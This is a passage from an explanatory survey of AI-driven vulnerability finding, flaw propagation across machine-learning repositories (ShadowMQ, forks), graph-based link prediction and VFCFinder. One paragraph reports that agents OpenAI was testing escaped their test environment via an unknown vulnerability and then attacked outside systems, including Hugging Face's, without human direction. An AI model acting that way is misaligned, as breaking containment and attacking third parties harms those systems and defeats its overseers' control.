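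The largest public trial of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition with $30.5 million in prizes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2023. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems" to find and repair flaws in open-source software automatically. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real projects so they could score each system against known answers. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the organisers accepted 42 submissions for the semifinal and that seven teams reached the final, where Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori took the top three places.

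Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the flaws that nobody planted are more informative. The systems reported 27 of these in six projects, including the data-transfer tool cURL, and engineers hired after the competition reproduced all 27. But some were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so an error alone doesn't count as a vulnerability there. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one of the 27. Maintainers had also fixed some of the flaws before the engineers got to them, probably because the teams had sent them fuzzing harnesses, which they then used to find the same bugs.

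Woeste concludes that the systems should check a project's documentation before reporting anything. That would help where the documentation specifies which behaviour the project treats as a security bug.

The teams released their systems as open source, but many depended on the competition's infrastructure and were difficult to run elsewhere. OSS-CRS, a framework that grew out of the competition, gives them a common interface. It can run several systems together on any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, and it limits each system's computing power and language-model use. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took on the project in April 2026.

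Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Developers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight when Woeste wrote about them. FuzzingBrain, another system from the competition, had found 62 in 26 projects. Developers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36 of those. In both cases, developers had confirmed a little over two-thirds. The others may also be real, since maintainers may not have answered yet.

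### What frontier models have found

The companies that build the most capable models have made much larger claims. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, nearly always without human help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) collects and grades such claims, separating results reported only by the developer from those that come with details anyone can check and those confirmed by an independent party.

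By their account, language models in 2024 mostly carried out single steps that people had planned, such as writing a fuzzing harness. By the middle of 2025 agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities without help once someone had given them a target. Several of the results have a known success rate:

| System | Date | Who judged the findings | Share judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | May 2025 | Maintainers | 94% |
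| XBOW | June 2025 | Organisations that take reports through HackerOne | 72% of 886 closed reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Independent security firms | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings |
| Aikido Attack | May 2026 | A security firm | 96% |

These shares measure precision. Lbath and colleagues do not assess recall because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the systems missed. The systems also worked on different software, so the table is not a ranking.

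The figure for Mythos Preview corresponds to nearly 1,600 genuine findings, which strongly supports Anthropic's claim that the model can find vulnerabilities in large numbers. This support is not fully independent because, although outside firms assessed the findings, the review cites only Anthropic's own publications for the result. The original claim of "thousands" also goes beyond the findings that the firms assessed.

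Despite Anthropic's restrictions on the model, others can soon get the same ability. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced on one company's code proved correct. Anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the program that directed it was also public. Both maintainers and attackers can therefore use similar tools on a project's code.

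Good results from selected systems don't mean that AI-written reports are usually right. The developers of curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of the findings in one later set. The difference may be mostly due to how carefully the senders tested each finding before reporting it.

CVE records are a stricter test than a developer's own count, because the organisation that issues the number has at least accepted the report. AI systems were credited with the discovery in 268 records in 2025 and in 2,290 from January to October 2026, which was less than 3% of all new records in those ten months. The true number is higher, because most records don't name the tool used. The total number of records more than doubled compared with the same months of 2025, and Lbath and colleagues rightly do not attribute the whole increase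 to AI.

An accepted fix is even better evidence. By October 2026, developers had fixed 82 of the 87 vulnerabilities that Google's agent Big Sleep had reported. They had fixed the vulnerabilities in about a quarter of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed, though a maintainer's workload can delay the fix for a valid report.

The review is a preprint, and agents running on Claude models did most of the reading and grading, including grading evidence about Claude. Two of the researchers checked every step of the resulting timeline and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in 90% of the steps they kept. The check makes gross errors unlikely, but it is less able to show whether the agents left out relevant evidence.

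### Agents and machine-learning software

None of the projects Woeste names is a machine-learning framework or a model server, and the review's totals cover all kinds of software. TransFuzz's 12 CVEs are better evidence for the frameworks than any of the larger numbers, although they came from a fuzzer that uses a language model, not from an agent that explores a project freely.

The best-documented case close to machine learning was unintended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. Without human direction, they then chose and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, and found further unknown vulnerabilities there. Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently confirmed the events. Nie and colleagues had found that security agents generally lack limits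 on what they may do, and this case shows why a maintainer who uses one should run it on an isolated machine. Because the attack targeted Hugging Face's running systems, it does not measure how well agents would do on the code of Transformers or Diffusers.

Language-model agents should have an advantage over classifiers on flaws that span several functions. An agent could follow a model's configuration through Transformers to the point where the library downloads code, and test whether the download still happens with trust_remote_code off. Flaws that appear only on certain GPUs are harder, because the agent needs the same hardware to reproduce them.

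Maintainers may not accept that a behavior is a flaw even if an agent can reproduce it. An agent could reliably show that a job submitted to Ray without a login runs on the cluster, and Anyscale would reply that Ray works as intended. An agent that has read Ray's documentation could instead report whether a particular installation is open to the internet, which its operator would want to know whether or not Anyscale considers this a flaw.

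## How flaws spread between AI repositories, and how hidden links are predicted

When an agent or a fuzzer finds a flaw in one project, others may have the same flaw, because developers of machine-learning software reuse much of each other's work. Files and version histories record some of the connections needed to identify the affected projects, but many are unrecorded, and researchers have begun to use graph neural networks to predict them.

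### Five ways a flaw can travel

Flaws that spread through dependencies are the easiest to trace, because a project lists the packages it installs. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare the listed packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, and upgrading the affected package usually removes the flaw.

A fork usually shares the original project's history up to the point of forking. If the original later fixes a flaw, the fork keeps the flaw until somebody applies the fix there too. Security researchers call this a one-day vulnerability, a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched in a particular place.

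Copied code is harder to trace because when a developer pastes in a file from another project, the two projects share no history and the source is not in any list of packages. The only record of the copying is a comment, if the developer leaves one.

Lazarine and colleagues suggest that vulnerabilities may also spread from GitHub to Hugging Face through models trained with flawed code. They did not test this, and it is doubtful for most software flaws. If a training script fails to check the size of an array, the mistake stays in the script because the finished model is a file of numbers. The model's users are at risk if the script saved those numbers with pickle, or if the model needs the developers' own Python code to run. In the second case, users receive the flawed code itself, so the flaw has spread as a dependency or a copy. An attacker who broke into the training process could alter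 the model's parameters, but the model would then carry the attacker's changes, not the original flaw.

Finally, many applications may rely on one running service. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes a 2026 flaw in the model server SGLang, CVE-2026-15977. If the operator had set only an administrator's key, the server's information page showed API keys, which are secret strings that let programs use a service. An application that used such a server was exposed even if its own code was sound. Scanning the application's repository would not find the problem, because no flawed code reaches its developers. However, the operator has only one server to repair.

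### ShadowMQ

In 2024 the security company Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages with recv_pyobj, a function from the Python version of the messaging library ZeroMQ. The function unpickles whatever arrives, and Llama Stack used it on a network connection without a login, which left Llama Stack open to the same kind of attack as LMCache. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company then found the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in five other programs for running language models. The table combines that account with The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025).

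| Project | CVE | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed by replacing pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Not fixed, but the affected engine is off by default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed by checking that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed by replacing pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data |
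| SGLang | None listed | Partly fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Not fixed |

Oligo attributes the spread to copying, and the evidence is good for two of the projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed the same logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no comparable evidence for Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve. Meta's flaw was only the first one that Oligo found, although The Hacker News calls it the root cause. The other projects' developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially since its documentation rarely warned of the danger.

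Looking for further cases by following copies of vLLM's file would lead to SGLang and Max Server but could miss TensorRT-LLM. Searching for code that unpickles ZeroMQ messages could find the flaw wherever it came from.

The same pattern was less dangerous in some projects than in others. In vLLM, the secondary machines of a cluster unpickled messages from the primary one. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) explains that an attacker first had to take over the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. The flaw affected only clusters that divided a model's calculations among several machines and used vLLM's older engine, V0, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0. The maintainers decided not to fix it because the change would have been extensive. Oligo Security lists the flaw as fixed, but anyone who turned V0 back on would still be exposed.

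SGLang's partial fixes left pickle in use elsewhere in the program. In March 2026, CERT/CC reported two more flaws of the same kind, one in the module that generates images and other media and one in a system that divides work between machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. CERT/CC reported the flaw in SGLang's backup system in July. According to its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the maintainers had not responded and no patch was available. They had begun replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the program, but pickle was still the default.

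Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It searched for the greeting that any ZeroMQ program sends, and many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable model servers. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working model servers.

### What a shared history can prove

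ShadowMQ was traceable partly because a programmer had left a comment. Forks usually record their exact origin, so they are a good test of how often a project known to be connected to flawed code has the flaw itself.

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on open-source software of all kinds in *Did You Forkget It?*. They used Software Heritage, a public archive that holds more than 5 billion commits and stores each shared commit only once, so forks appear as branches of a single history. For each vulnerability, their program starts at the commit that introduced it and moves forward through every repository that builds on that commit. The program marks a commit as patched if that commit is the fix or if any commit directly before it is already patched. The remaining commits are potentially vulnerable.

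One fork they examined was PANDA, a tool for analysing programs. Its developers forked it from QEMU, which imitates one computer on another, and have worked on it separately for more than a decade. OSV's database covered QEMU's commits but not commits that exist only in PANDA. A developer who looked up PANDA's current version there would not have learned of CVE-2019-13164, a serious flaw that QEMU had already fixed.

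Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks with potentially vulnerable commits of their own. In 1.7 million of these, the latest version of at least one branch still lacked a fix. Most of these forks probably have no users, because people often fork a project only to propose a change to it. Only 1,364 had more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and more than 10 forks of their own.

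The researchers then narrowed the search to severe vulnerabilities in popular forks that were still active, which left 1,040 pairs of a fork and a vulnerability. In 454 of these pairs, the fork no longer contained a file that the fix had changed, so the flaw was probably gone too. They removed these pairs, along with those where the vulnerability's record did not clearly identify the fix or developers had already copied the fix into the fork. They then read the code for the remaining 195 pairs. The fix was missing in 135, a precision of 69%, and in the other 60 someone had fixed the problem in a different way. Precision was 41% before the researchers removed the copied fixes, because the program could not yet recognise most of them by itself.

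Even 69% is probably too high an estimate of real vulnerabilities. The researchers contacted the forks' maintainers and received answers about 13 of the 135 pairs that had passed the researchers' own check. The maintainers confirmed nine and rejected four. If the same proportion held for all 135, about 93 would be real, just under half of the 195. Thirteen answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a fork can lack a patch without being vulnerable. Lefeuvre and colleagues defined "vulnerable" as lacking a known patch and did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

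### The Indiana University collection

In the largest attempt to map flaws across AI repositories, Lazarine and colleagues at Indiana University gathered 39,115 GitHub repositories. They collected some from links in 9,422 AI research papers and others from links on the pages of 373,634 Hugging Face models. They added the repositories that Hugging Face publishes on GitHub, all forks of those, and 990 more found by searching for "huggingface". They then scanned the repositories with Bandit, Flawfinder and Semgrep, which produced 6,751,739 alerts.

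| Source of repositories | Repositories | Alerts | High-severity alerts per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 14.1 |
| Hugging Face model pages | 6,554 | 510,346 | 5.0 |
| Hugging Face's own | 111 | 1,915 | 6.2 |
| Forks of Hugging Face's own | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 19.2 |
| Search for "huggingface" | 990 | 79,899 | 6.0 |
| All | 39,115 | 6,751,739 | 16.0 |

Nobody has confirmed these alerts, and 86% of them come from forks. The paper reports an average of 12 high-severity alerts per fork, but its totals give an average of 19.

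Most of the collection came from an earlier project, *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, in which Kathikar, Nair and colleagues scanned the last three groups in the table. Both studies report identical counts for these groups, which account for 88% of the alerts. The later study added the repositories from papers and model pages, which together have about 835,000 alerts.

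Copying inflates the alert totals. Transformers alone had 516 of the 734 alerts for unsafe deserialization in Hugging Face's own repositories, and each complete fork of the same version produces the same alerts again because it contains the same code. Counting the repeated alerts separately makes sense for measuring how many copies exist, but it greatly overstates how many different mistakes developers have made.

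The second most common type of alert in the forks, with about 250,000 cases, flags PyTorch programs that do not "pin" memory. Pinning keeps data at a fixed place in the computer's memory so that a GPU can copy it faster, so not pinning mainly affects speed. Kathikar and colleagues instead describe pinning as a way to restrict access to data. They also list unsafe-deserialization alerts in 241,207 "distinct repositories", but they scanned only 28,067 forks, so this figure must count something else, perhaps files.

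Indiana University's account of the earlier project claims that people who fork a repository often introduce new vulnerabilities or keep ones that the original has since fixed. Both surely happen, but the totals don't show how often. An average fork has 172 low-severity alerts, while Hugging Face's 111 repositories have only 130 between them, so copying the scanned versions can't explain the forks' alerts. The people who made the forks may have added code or kept older versions, or the scanners may have run with different settings on the two groups. To find out, researchers would have to compare each fork with the original as it was at the time of forking and as it is now.

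The number of models that link to code is also uncertain. Lazarine and colleagues write that 241,403 models, or 11% of their collection, link to GitHub, but that many models would be 65% of the collection. The count is more likely to be wrong than the percentage. Their counts for the three most-linked kinds of model, plus models without a category, add up to 47,406, or 13% of the collection, and the other kinds would add only a little. In the earlier project, 9% of about 110,000 model pages mentioned a GitHub repository.

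Roughly nine in ten models have no recorded link to any code. Where a link exists, it may lead to the code that trained the model, a dataset, or a tool for running the model. Kathikar and colleagues left separating these cases to future work. Until someone does that, the collection can't be used to count how many models come from code with a particular flaw.

### Turning repositories into a graph

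Because so few links are recorded, some of the same researchers turned to link prediction, which starts by building a graph from the information that GitHub does have. *Suggesting Alternatives for Potentially Insecure Artificial Intelligence Repositories* (Lazarine, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) built one for 990 repositories related to Hugging Face. Each repository is a node, and an edge connects two repositories if they share a developer.

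The researchers built four graphs, one for each way a developer can be involved with a repository: forking it, reporting an issue, watching it for news, or submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code). They gave each node two sets of features: an embedding of the repository's name, description and introductory text, and the number of alerts of each type from the three scanners.

An edge in these graphs connects two repositories that share people, even if they share no code. For example, someone who watches both a speech recogniser and a robot simulator connects the two. Pull requests are better evidence of shared code, because someone who has changed the code of both projects could have copied some of it from one to the other. They are also the rarest of the four kinds of activity, with 3,071 in the collection against 27,786 watches.

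A graph autoencoder then compresses this information. Its first half, the encoder, is a graph neural network, and its second half, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the graph from the repositories' embeddings. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, used a very simple decoder. It multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings, adds up the results (the inner product) and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

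score(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h_i · h_j))

where h_i and h_j are the embeddings of repositories i and j. Suppose that three repositories have these embeddings:

A = (1, 0.5), B = (0.8, 1), C = (−1, 0.2)

For A and B, the inner product is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79. For A and C, it is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.9, which gives a score of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the decoder predicts a link between A and B but not between A and C.

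The score for A and B is the same as the score for B and A, so it can't show which repository copied from the other. Some decoders take direction into account, such as the one in *Gravity-Inspired Graph Autoencoders for Directed Link Prediction* (2019). For code, dates may be a simpler way to tell, since a copy cannot be older than its original.

### Deciding which neighbours matter

A basic graph neural network averages a node's neighbours, so an important neighbour counts no more than an irrelevant one. The graph attention autoencoder, or GATE, weights them instead. Salehi (2019), in *Graph Attention Auto-Encoders*, computes the relevance of neighbour j to node i as

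e_ij = sigmoid(s · σ(W h_i) + r · σ(W h_j))

where sigmoid is the function that the simple decoder uses to turn a sum into a score. W and σ have the same roles as in a basic graph neural network, and the network also learns the two lists s and r. It then converts the relevance values into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(e_ij) / (sum of exp(e_il) over all neighbours l of i, including i itself)

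The new embedding of node i is the weighted sum over the same neighbours:

new h_i = sum of a_ij × σ(W h_j)

If a repository has a relevance of 0.9 to itself and its two neighbours have relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The irrelevant neighbour keeps a substantial weight because the sigmoid function limits every relevance value to between 0 and 1, so no neighbour can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The embedding of a repository with thousands of loosely related neighbours could therefore reflect little of its few important connections.

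The decoder applies the same kind of weighted sum in reverse, layer by layer, to recover each node's original features. Training minimises

loss = sum over i of |x_i − x̂_i| − λ × (sum of log score(i, j) over all linked i and j)

The first part of the loss measures the distance between each node's features x_i and the reconstructed version x̂_i. The second part is smaller when linked nodes have similar embeddings, and λ sets its weight. If A and B in the example are linked, they add 0.24 × λ to the loss. A link between A and C would add 1.24 × λ, so training would move their embeddings closer together.

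The formula does not penalize a high score for two unlinked repositories because, Salehi argues, unlinked nodes may still be similar. This suits repositories, where a missing link may only mean that nobody recorded it, but it also means that training does little to keep the scores of unrelated pairs low. *Revisiting Graph Autoencoders as Implicit Contrastive Learners* (2024) describes the usual alternative, which samples unlinked pairs and trains the network to distinguish them from real links. Some of those pairs may be the hidden links that researchers hope to find, in which case the network learns to reject them.

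Salehi tested GATE on sorting scientific papers by topic, not on predicting links. On Cora, a standard set of 2,708 papers, it got 83.2% right, compared with 81.8% for Kipf and Welling's earlier graph autoencoder. Removing the attention weights lowered accuracy more than removing any other component. The results support using attention to recognise a topic, but two repositories on the same topic may share no code.

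### SSAIF-GATE

*Protecting the Linked Artificial Intelligence Repositories on Open Source Software Platforms* (Lazarine, Samtani and colleagues, 2026) adapts GATE to AI repositories and calls the result SSAIF-GATE, for "Self-Supervised AI-Feature Aware Graph Attention Autoencoder". Lazarine (2026) presents this work, which aims to detect links that are not recorded in any file, as the first part of a dissertation on vulnerabilities in open-source AI.

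The new attention mechanism uses the AI terms that two repositories share, which could help find links that ordinary features miss. For example, two projects' descriptions may be worded quite differently but both include an unusual model design, which would suggest that one project drew on the other. Common terms such as "transformer" or "fine-tuning" are weaker evidence because they appear in thousands of unrelated projects.

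The training is self-supervised, so the network learns from tasks built from the graph itself, without people labelling thousands of pairs. For example, a program can hide some edges and train the network to restore them. It can also hide some of a node's features and train the network to fill them in, which *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls attribute masking. SSAIF-GATE's training task works at several levels of the network's structure. Self-supervised training is sensible when known links are scarce, but a network trained to restore recorded links may become best at finding similar ones. It could still miss a link that left no trace in people or text.

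SSAIF-GATE had an area under the curve (AUC) of 94.8% and an average precision of 96.1%, better than the other graph methods in the comparison. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair without one. Average precision comes from a list of pairs in order of score. At each true link, one computes the precision of the list down to that point, and then averages the results. If the list runs link, link, non-link, link, the average precision is

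(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 92%

The AUC of the same list is only 67%, because one of the three links ranks below the non-link. Average precision makes this ranking look better than it is because three of the four pairs are links.

A link predictor can score well on a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, yet make mostly false predictions when true links are rare. Kipf and Welling tested their autoencoder on equal numbers of removed links and random unlinked pairs, and many later researchers did the same. SSAIF-GATE's two scores are close to each other, as is typical of such a balanced test. But the 990 repositories form 489,555 pairs, of which perhaps 5,000 have a real link. A predictor with an AUC of about 95% could find 88% of those links while wrongly flagging 12% of the other pairs. Its predictions would then include 4,400 real links and about 58,000 false ones, a precision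 of 7%. A reviewer would therefore do best to start with the highest-scoring pairs.

Random pairs are also easy to reject. A speech recogniser and a robot simulator, for example, differ in nearly every feature. It is much harder to tell whether two text-processing libraries share code or only cover the same subject, and a maintainer would care most about such pairs.

### From a link to an inherited flaw

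The meaning of SSAIF-GATE's scores for security depends on what counted as a true link. If it was a fork, the label is reliable, but GitHub already records most forks, so there would need to be evidence that the method also works for copies GitHub does not record. If it was a shared developer, a correct prediction means only that the same people take an interest in both projects. The best label for this purpose would be copied code confirmed by comparing files, but such labels take a lot of work to produce.

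Even a correctly predicted link between two repositories does not establish that they share a flaw. The file they have in common may be unrelated to the flaw, or one repository may have copied the file before the flaw was introduced or after it was fixed. The developers may also have rewritten the dangerous code, or use it in a way that no outsider can reach. Lefeuvre and colleagues knew the exact history of every fork they checked, yet in 31% of their final pairs the fix was present in another form. A predicted link gives less information than a known shared history, so predictions alone are unlikely to be more accurate.

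Comparing the code directly can answer some of these questions. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite a study in which Yi and others searched 16 forks of two blockchain projects for copies of flawed code and found unpatched vulnerabilities in 13 of them. For ShadowMQ, a text search for the receiving function would have been a good start. Both methods lead a reviewer to a particular line of code without needing a neural network.

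Link prediction is most useful for deciding where to look first. Someone who has found a flaw in a small library could take the hundred repositories most likely to be linked to it, compare their code with the library's, and test any matches. Link prediction may also help with projects whose developers have changed copied code too much for a comparison to detect, although the flaw is then more likely to have disappeared too. An AUC doesn't measure how many real inherited flaws reviewers would find in a fixed amount of time, so a fair trial would compare that number for predicted links, text searches and code comparison.

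### Suggesting a safer repository

The 2024 graph had a different purpose, which was to help developers who find that a repository has many alerts and want another that does the same job. Lazarine and colleagues compared 11 ways of producing embeddings for this. Once each repository has an embedding, the program ranks the others by cosine similarity:

similarity = (h_i · h_j) / (length of h_i × length of h_j)

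The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. Dividing by their lengths prevents a repository from ranking highly just because its embedding contains large numbers.

The researchers judged each method by how well its embeddings reconstructed the shared-developer graph. Their measure, mean average precision, is high when a repository's real neighbours rank near the top. A graph convolutional autoencoder did best on three of the four graphs, with scores between 0.336 and 0.487 across all four. GATE came second on two of them.

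Adding the alert counts to the features lowered the best method's scores by 11.6% on the issue graph, 18.9% on the fork graph and 19.8% on the watch graph. The researchers conclude that these methods have difficulty combining a repository's function, its vulnerabilities and its connections. However, there is little reason to expect repositories that share developers to have similar numbers of alerts, so the counts may have been noise for this task.

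Including the alert counts could also defeat the purpose of the search. Cosine similarity is higher between repositories with similar features, so a project with hundreds of alerts would tend to match others with hundreds. It would be better to use text and connections to find repositories with the same function, and then compare their security.

A more basic limitation is that the measure does not test the suggestions. A method could reconstruct the graph perfectly and still recommend a repository that can't do what the developer needs. The researchers give one example instead. For HugNLP, a text-processing library with 248 alerts, the program suggested three repositories with far fewer: KNN-Transformers with nine, T5-flax-gcp with two and T2t-tuner with one.

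A repository may have fewer alerts only because it has less code. HugNLP is a general library, while T5-flax-gcp is a tutorial for training one kind of model. A developer who needs several of HugNLP's functions could not switch to the tutorial, and adding those functions to it might produce just as many alerts. Comparing alerts per line of code would be fairer, though it would still count false alarms. T2t-tuner had only 18 stars and three forks, and the researchers present this as a sign that the program can find projects that developers would otherwise overlook. Such low numbers may also mean that few people have examined the code or would notice if its maintainer stopped fixing it.

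The scanners examined only the code in each repository, not the packages it installs. HugNLP and T2t-tuner both build on Transformers, so a developer who switched from one to the other could still be exposed to a flaw in Transformers.

The alert counts are not consistent either. The paper reports 75,496 alerts, which matches the sum of its four categories, but its counts by severity (3,990 high, 10,141 medium and 65,902 low) add up to 80,033. The later pipeline study gives a third total, 79,899, for 990 repositories found with nearly the same search. The differences are too small to affect the comparison with HugNLP, but they matter to a developer choosing between a repository with one alert and another with two.

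Lazarine plans a successor that would also measure how much switching repositories reduces vulnerabilities. To be meaningful, the measurement would have to count confirmed flaws, include those in installed packages, and compare repositories that can do the same work.

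## Linking a vulnerability to its advisory, its patch and its remedy

A developer whose project contains flawed code can rarely switch to another repository quickly, so the usual next step is to find out exactly what is wrong and how others have fixed it. This information often exists, but it is scattered across several sources. An advisory describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The fix is a commit, one of perhaps thousands in the project's history, and its message may not mention security. A scanner's alert gives a file, a line and a type of weakness, but does not refer to the advisory or the fix.

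Researchers have tried to link an advisory to the commit that fixed the flaw, an advisory to the function that contained the flaw, and a vulnerability to a remediation, which can be a patch, an upgrade, a changed setting or a replacement. The link to the commit is the most basic. A fork's maintainer needs it to copy the fix, and a tool needs it to check whether a project already has that fix. The link is often missing. Dunlap, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *VFCFinder*, counted 9,764 advisories in GitHub's database up to the end of 2022 and found that 6,159 (63%) had no link to a patch.

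### How a model learns to match two texts

A text search can easily match an advisory to its fixing commit when the two use similar wording. An advisory for the web server Undertow describes a "buffer leak on incoming WebSocket PONG message(s)", and the commit message uses almost the same words. The search fails when the wording differs, for example if an advisory describes code execution through a settings file and the commit message mentions only a switch to a safe loader.

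A matching model turns both texts into embeddings and compares them by cosine similarity. For the comparison to work, a text about a flaw and a text about its fix must get similar embeddings even if they share few words. Contrastive learning trains a model to do this with true pairs, such as an advisory and its known fix, and false pairs, such as the same advisory and an unrelated commit. Training pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. A common loss for an advisory a with the true fix c is

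loss = −log [ exp(sim(a, c) / τ) / (sum of exp(sim(a, k) / τ) over all candidates k, including c) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ, the "temperature", is a small number that the developers choose. The fraction is the true fix's share of the total, so the loss is close to zero when the true fix is much more similar to the advisory than any other candidate.

Suppose that τ is 0.1, that the true fix has a similarity of 0.6 to the advisory, and that two other commits have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The three terms are

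exp(6) ≈ 403, exp(5) ≈ 148, exp(1) ≈ 2.7

The true fix has a share of 403 / 554 ≈ 0.73, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.32. If training raises the true fix's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the closest rival's to 0.3, the share rises to 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01. The rival with similarity 0.5 contributes about 55 times as much to the sum as the commit with similarity 0.1, so most of the correction goes to the candidate the model is most likely to confuse with the true fix.

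The choice of false pairs therefore matters a great deal. The model learns little from a commit in an unrelated project, which is easy to reject, and much more from a commit in the same release that repairs a similar flaw. As in link prediction, though, some supposedly false pairs may be true, such as an advisory paired with the same fix applied to an older version.

*Linking Exploits from the Dark Web to Known Vulnerabilities* (Samtani, Chai and Chen, 2022) applies a related method to other kinds of security text. It connects attack tools with the vulnerabilities they exploit using a deep structured semantic model, a network that places two kinds of text in a common space.

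### VFCFinder

VFCFinder (for "vulnerability-fixing commit") takes an advisory and returns the five commits most likely to be the fix. The advisory gives the first fixed version, and the project's version tags show which release came before it, so VFCFinder first narrows the search to the commits between the two. When Dunlap and colleagues checked this approach on advisories with known fixes, about 65% of the fixes were in that range, and another 29% were copies of a fix in that range.

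VFCFinder then computes five features for each commit in the window.

| Feature | How VFCFinder computes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the commit fixes a vulnerability | CodeBERT, a small language model for text and code, reads the message and the changed code | 0.84 for a CKEditor fix with the message "Code refactoring" |
| Type of vulnerability | A second CodeBERT model predicts a broad category, which the program compares with the advisory's | An injection flaw in both |
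| Similarity of message and advisory | Cosine similarity of their embeddings | 0.88 for the Undertow fix, −0.01 for a fix with a vague message |
| Position in the window | The commit's rank divided by the number of commits | 31/32 ≈ 0.97 for a fix just before the release |
| Identifier | A search of the message for the advisory's CVE or GitHub number | Present or absent |

A set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, combines the features into one score. The embeddings come from a ready-made sentence model, so only the other parts had to be trained on security data.

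Dunlap and colleagues tested the program on advisories it had not seen during training, from a collection covering 2,138 projects and nine programming languages. It ranked the right commit first for 80.0% of the advisories and in the top five for 96.6%. A quarter of the windows had fewer than five commits, so the top five always included the fix, but excluding those windows lowers the second figure only to about 95%.

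Window size has a larger effect on the top choice. The program ranked the right commit first 85.8% of the time in the three-quarters of windows that had at most 44 commits. Together with the overall figure, this implies that it did so only about 63% of the time in the largest quarter. Big machine-learning frameworks often have hundreds or thousands of commits between releases, so the lower figure better indicates how the program would do on them.

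An older tool, VCMatch, put the right commit first for only 44.0% of the advisories in this collection, compared with 89.6% on its own test data. The comparison favours VFCFinder, which had trained on other advisories from the same collection. VCMatch had trained on ten well-run projects, including FFmpeg, which requires contributors to summarise each bug in the commit message. A more convincing test is the reverse one, on VCMatch's ten projects, which were new to VFCFinder. There, VFCFinder put the right commit first 81.9% of the time and in the top five 97.3% of the time, slightly more than VCMatch's 94.3%. VCMatch's training also used random commits from each project's whole history as false examples. A model can reject many of these by date alone, which doesn't help it choose between neighbouring commits.

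The CKEditor fix shows how the extra features help. Its commit message doesn't describe the flaw, and it was one of 78 commits in the window. VCMatch ranked it 38th, while VFCFinder ranked it third. VFCFinder does worse when a release fixes several similar flaws. One Jenkins release had seven advisories. For one of them, VFCFinder ranked the correct commit seventh out of 82, and three of the other six advisories described the same broad type of flaw.

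The researchers also tried VFCFinder on the 6,159 advisories that had no link to a fix. It could run on only 3,343 of them, because the others had no known repository, no fixed version, no version tags or no earlier version to start from. In a random sample of 334 of these 3,343, the program's list of five commits included the fix for 296, or 89%. The paper's figure of 96.1% leaves out the advisories for which the researchers could not find a fix. If the sample is typical, the program could list the right commit for nearly half of the 6,159 advisories, and some of the rest have no fix to find.

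The team submitted 308 links to GitHub, including 12 that VFCFinder had ranked below fifth place. GitHub's security staff reviewed and accepted all of them. This is good evidence that the method is useful in practice, but people had checked each link before submitting it. If a database automatically accepted the top-ranked commit, about one link in five would be wrong.

### The function at fault

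A dependency scanner produces a warning for every project that installs an affected package, even if the project never uses the flawed part. Reachability analysis can remove many of these warnings by tracing function calls from the project's own code and checking whether any path leads to the flawed function. If none does, the flaw is less urgent. The analysis needs the function's name, but most advisories give only the package and version.

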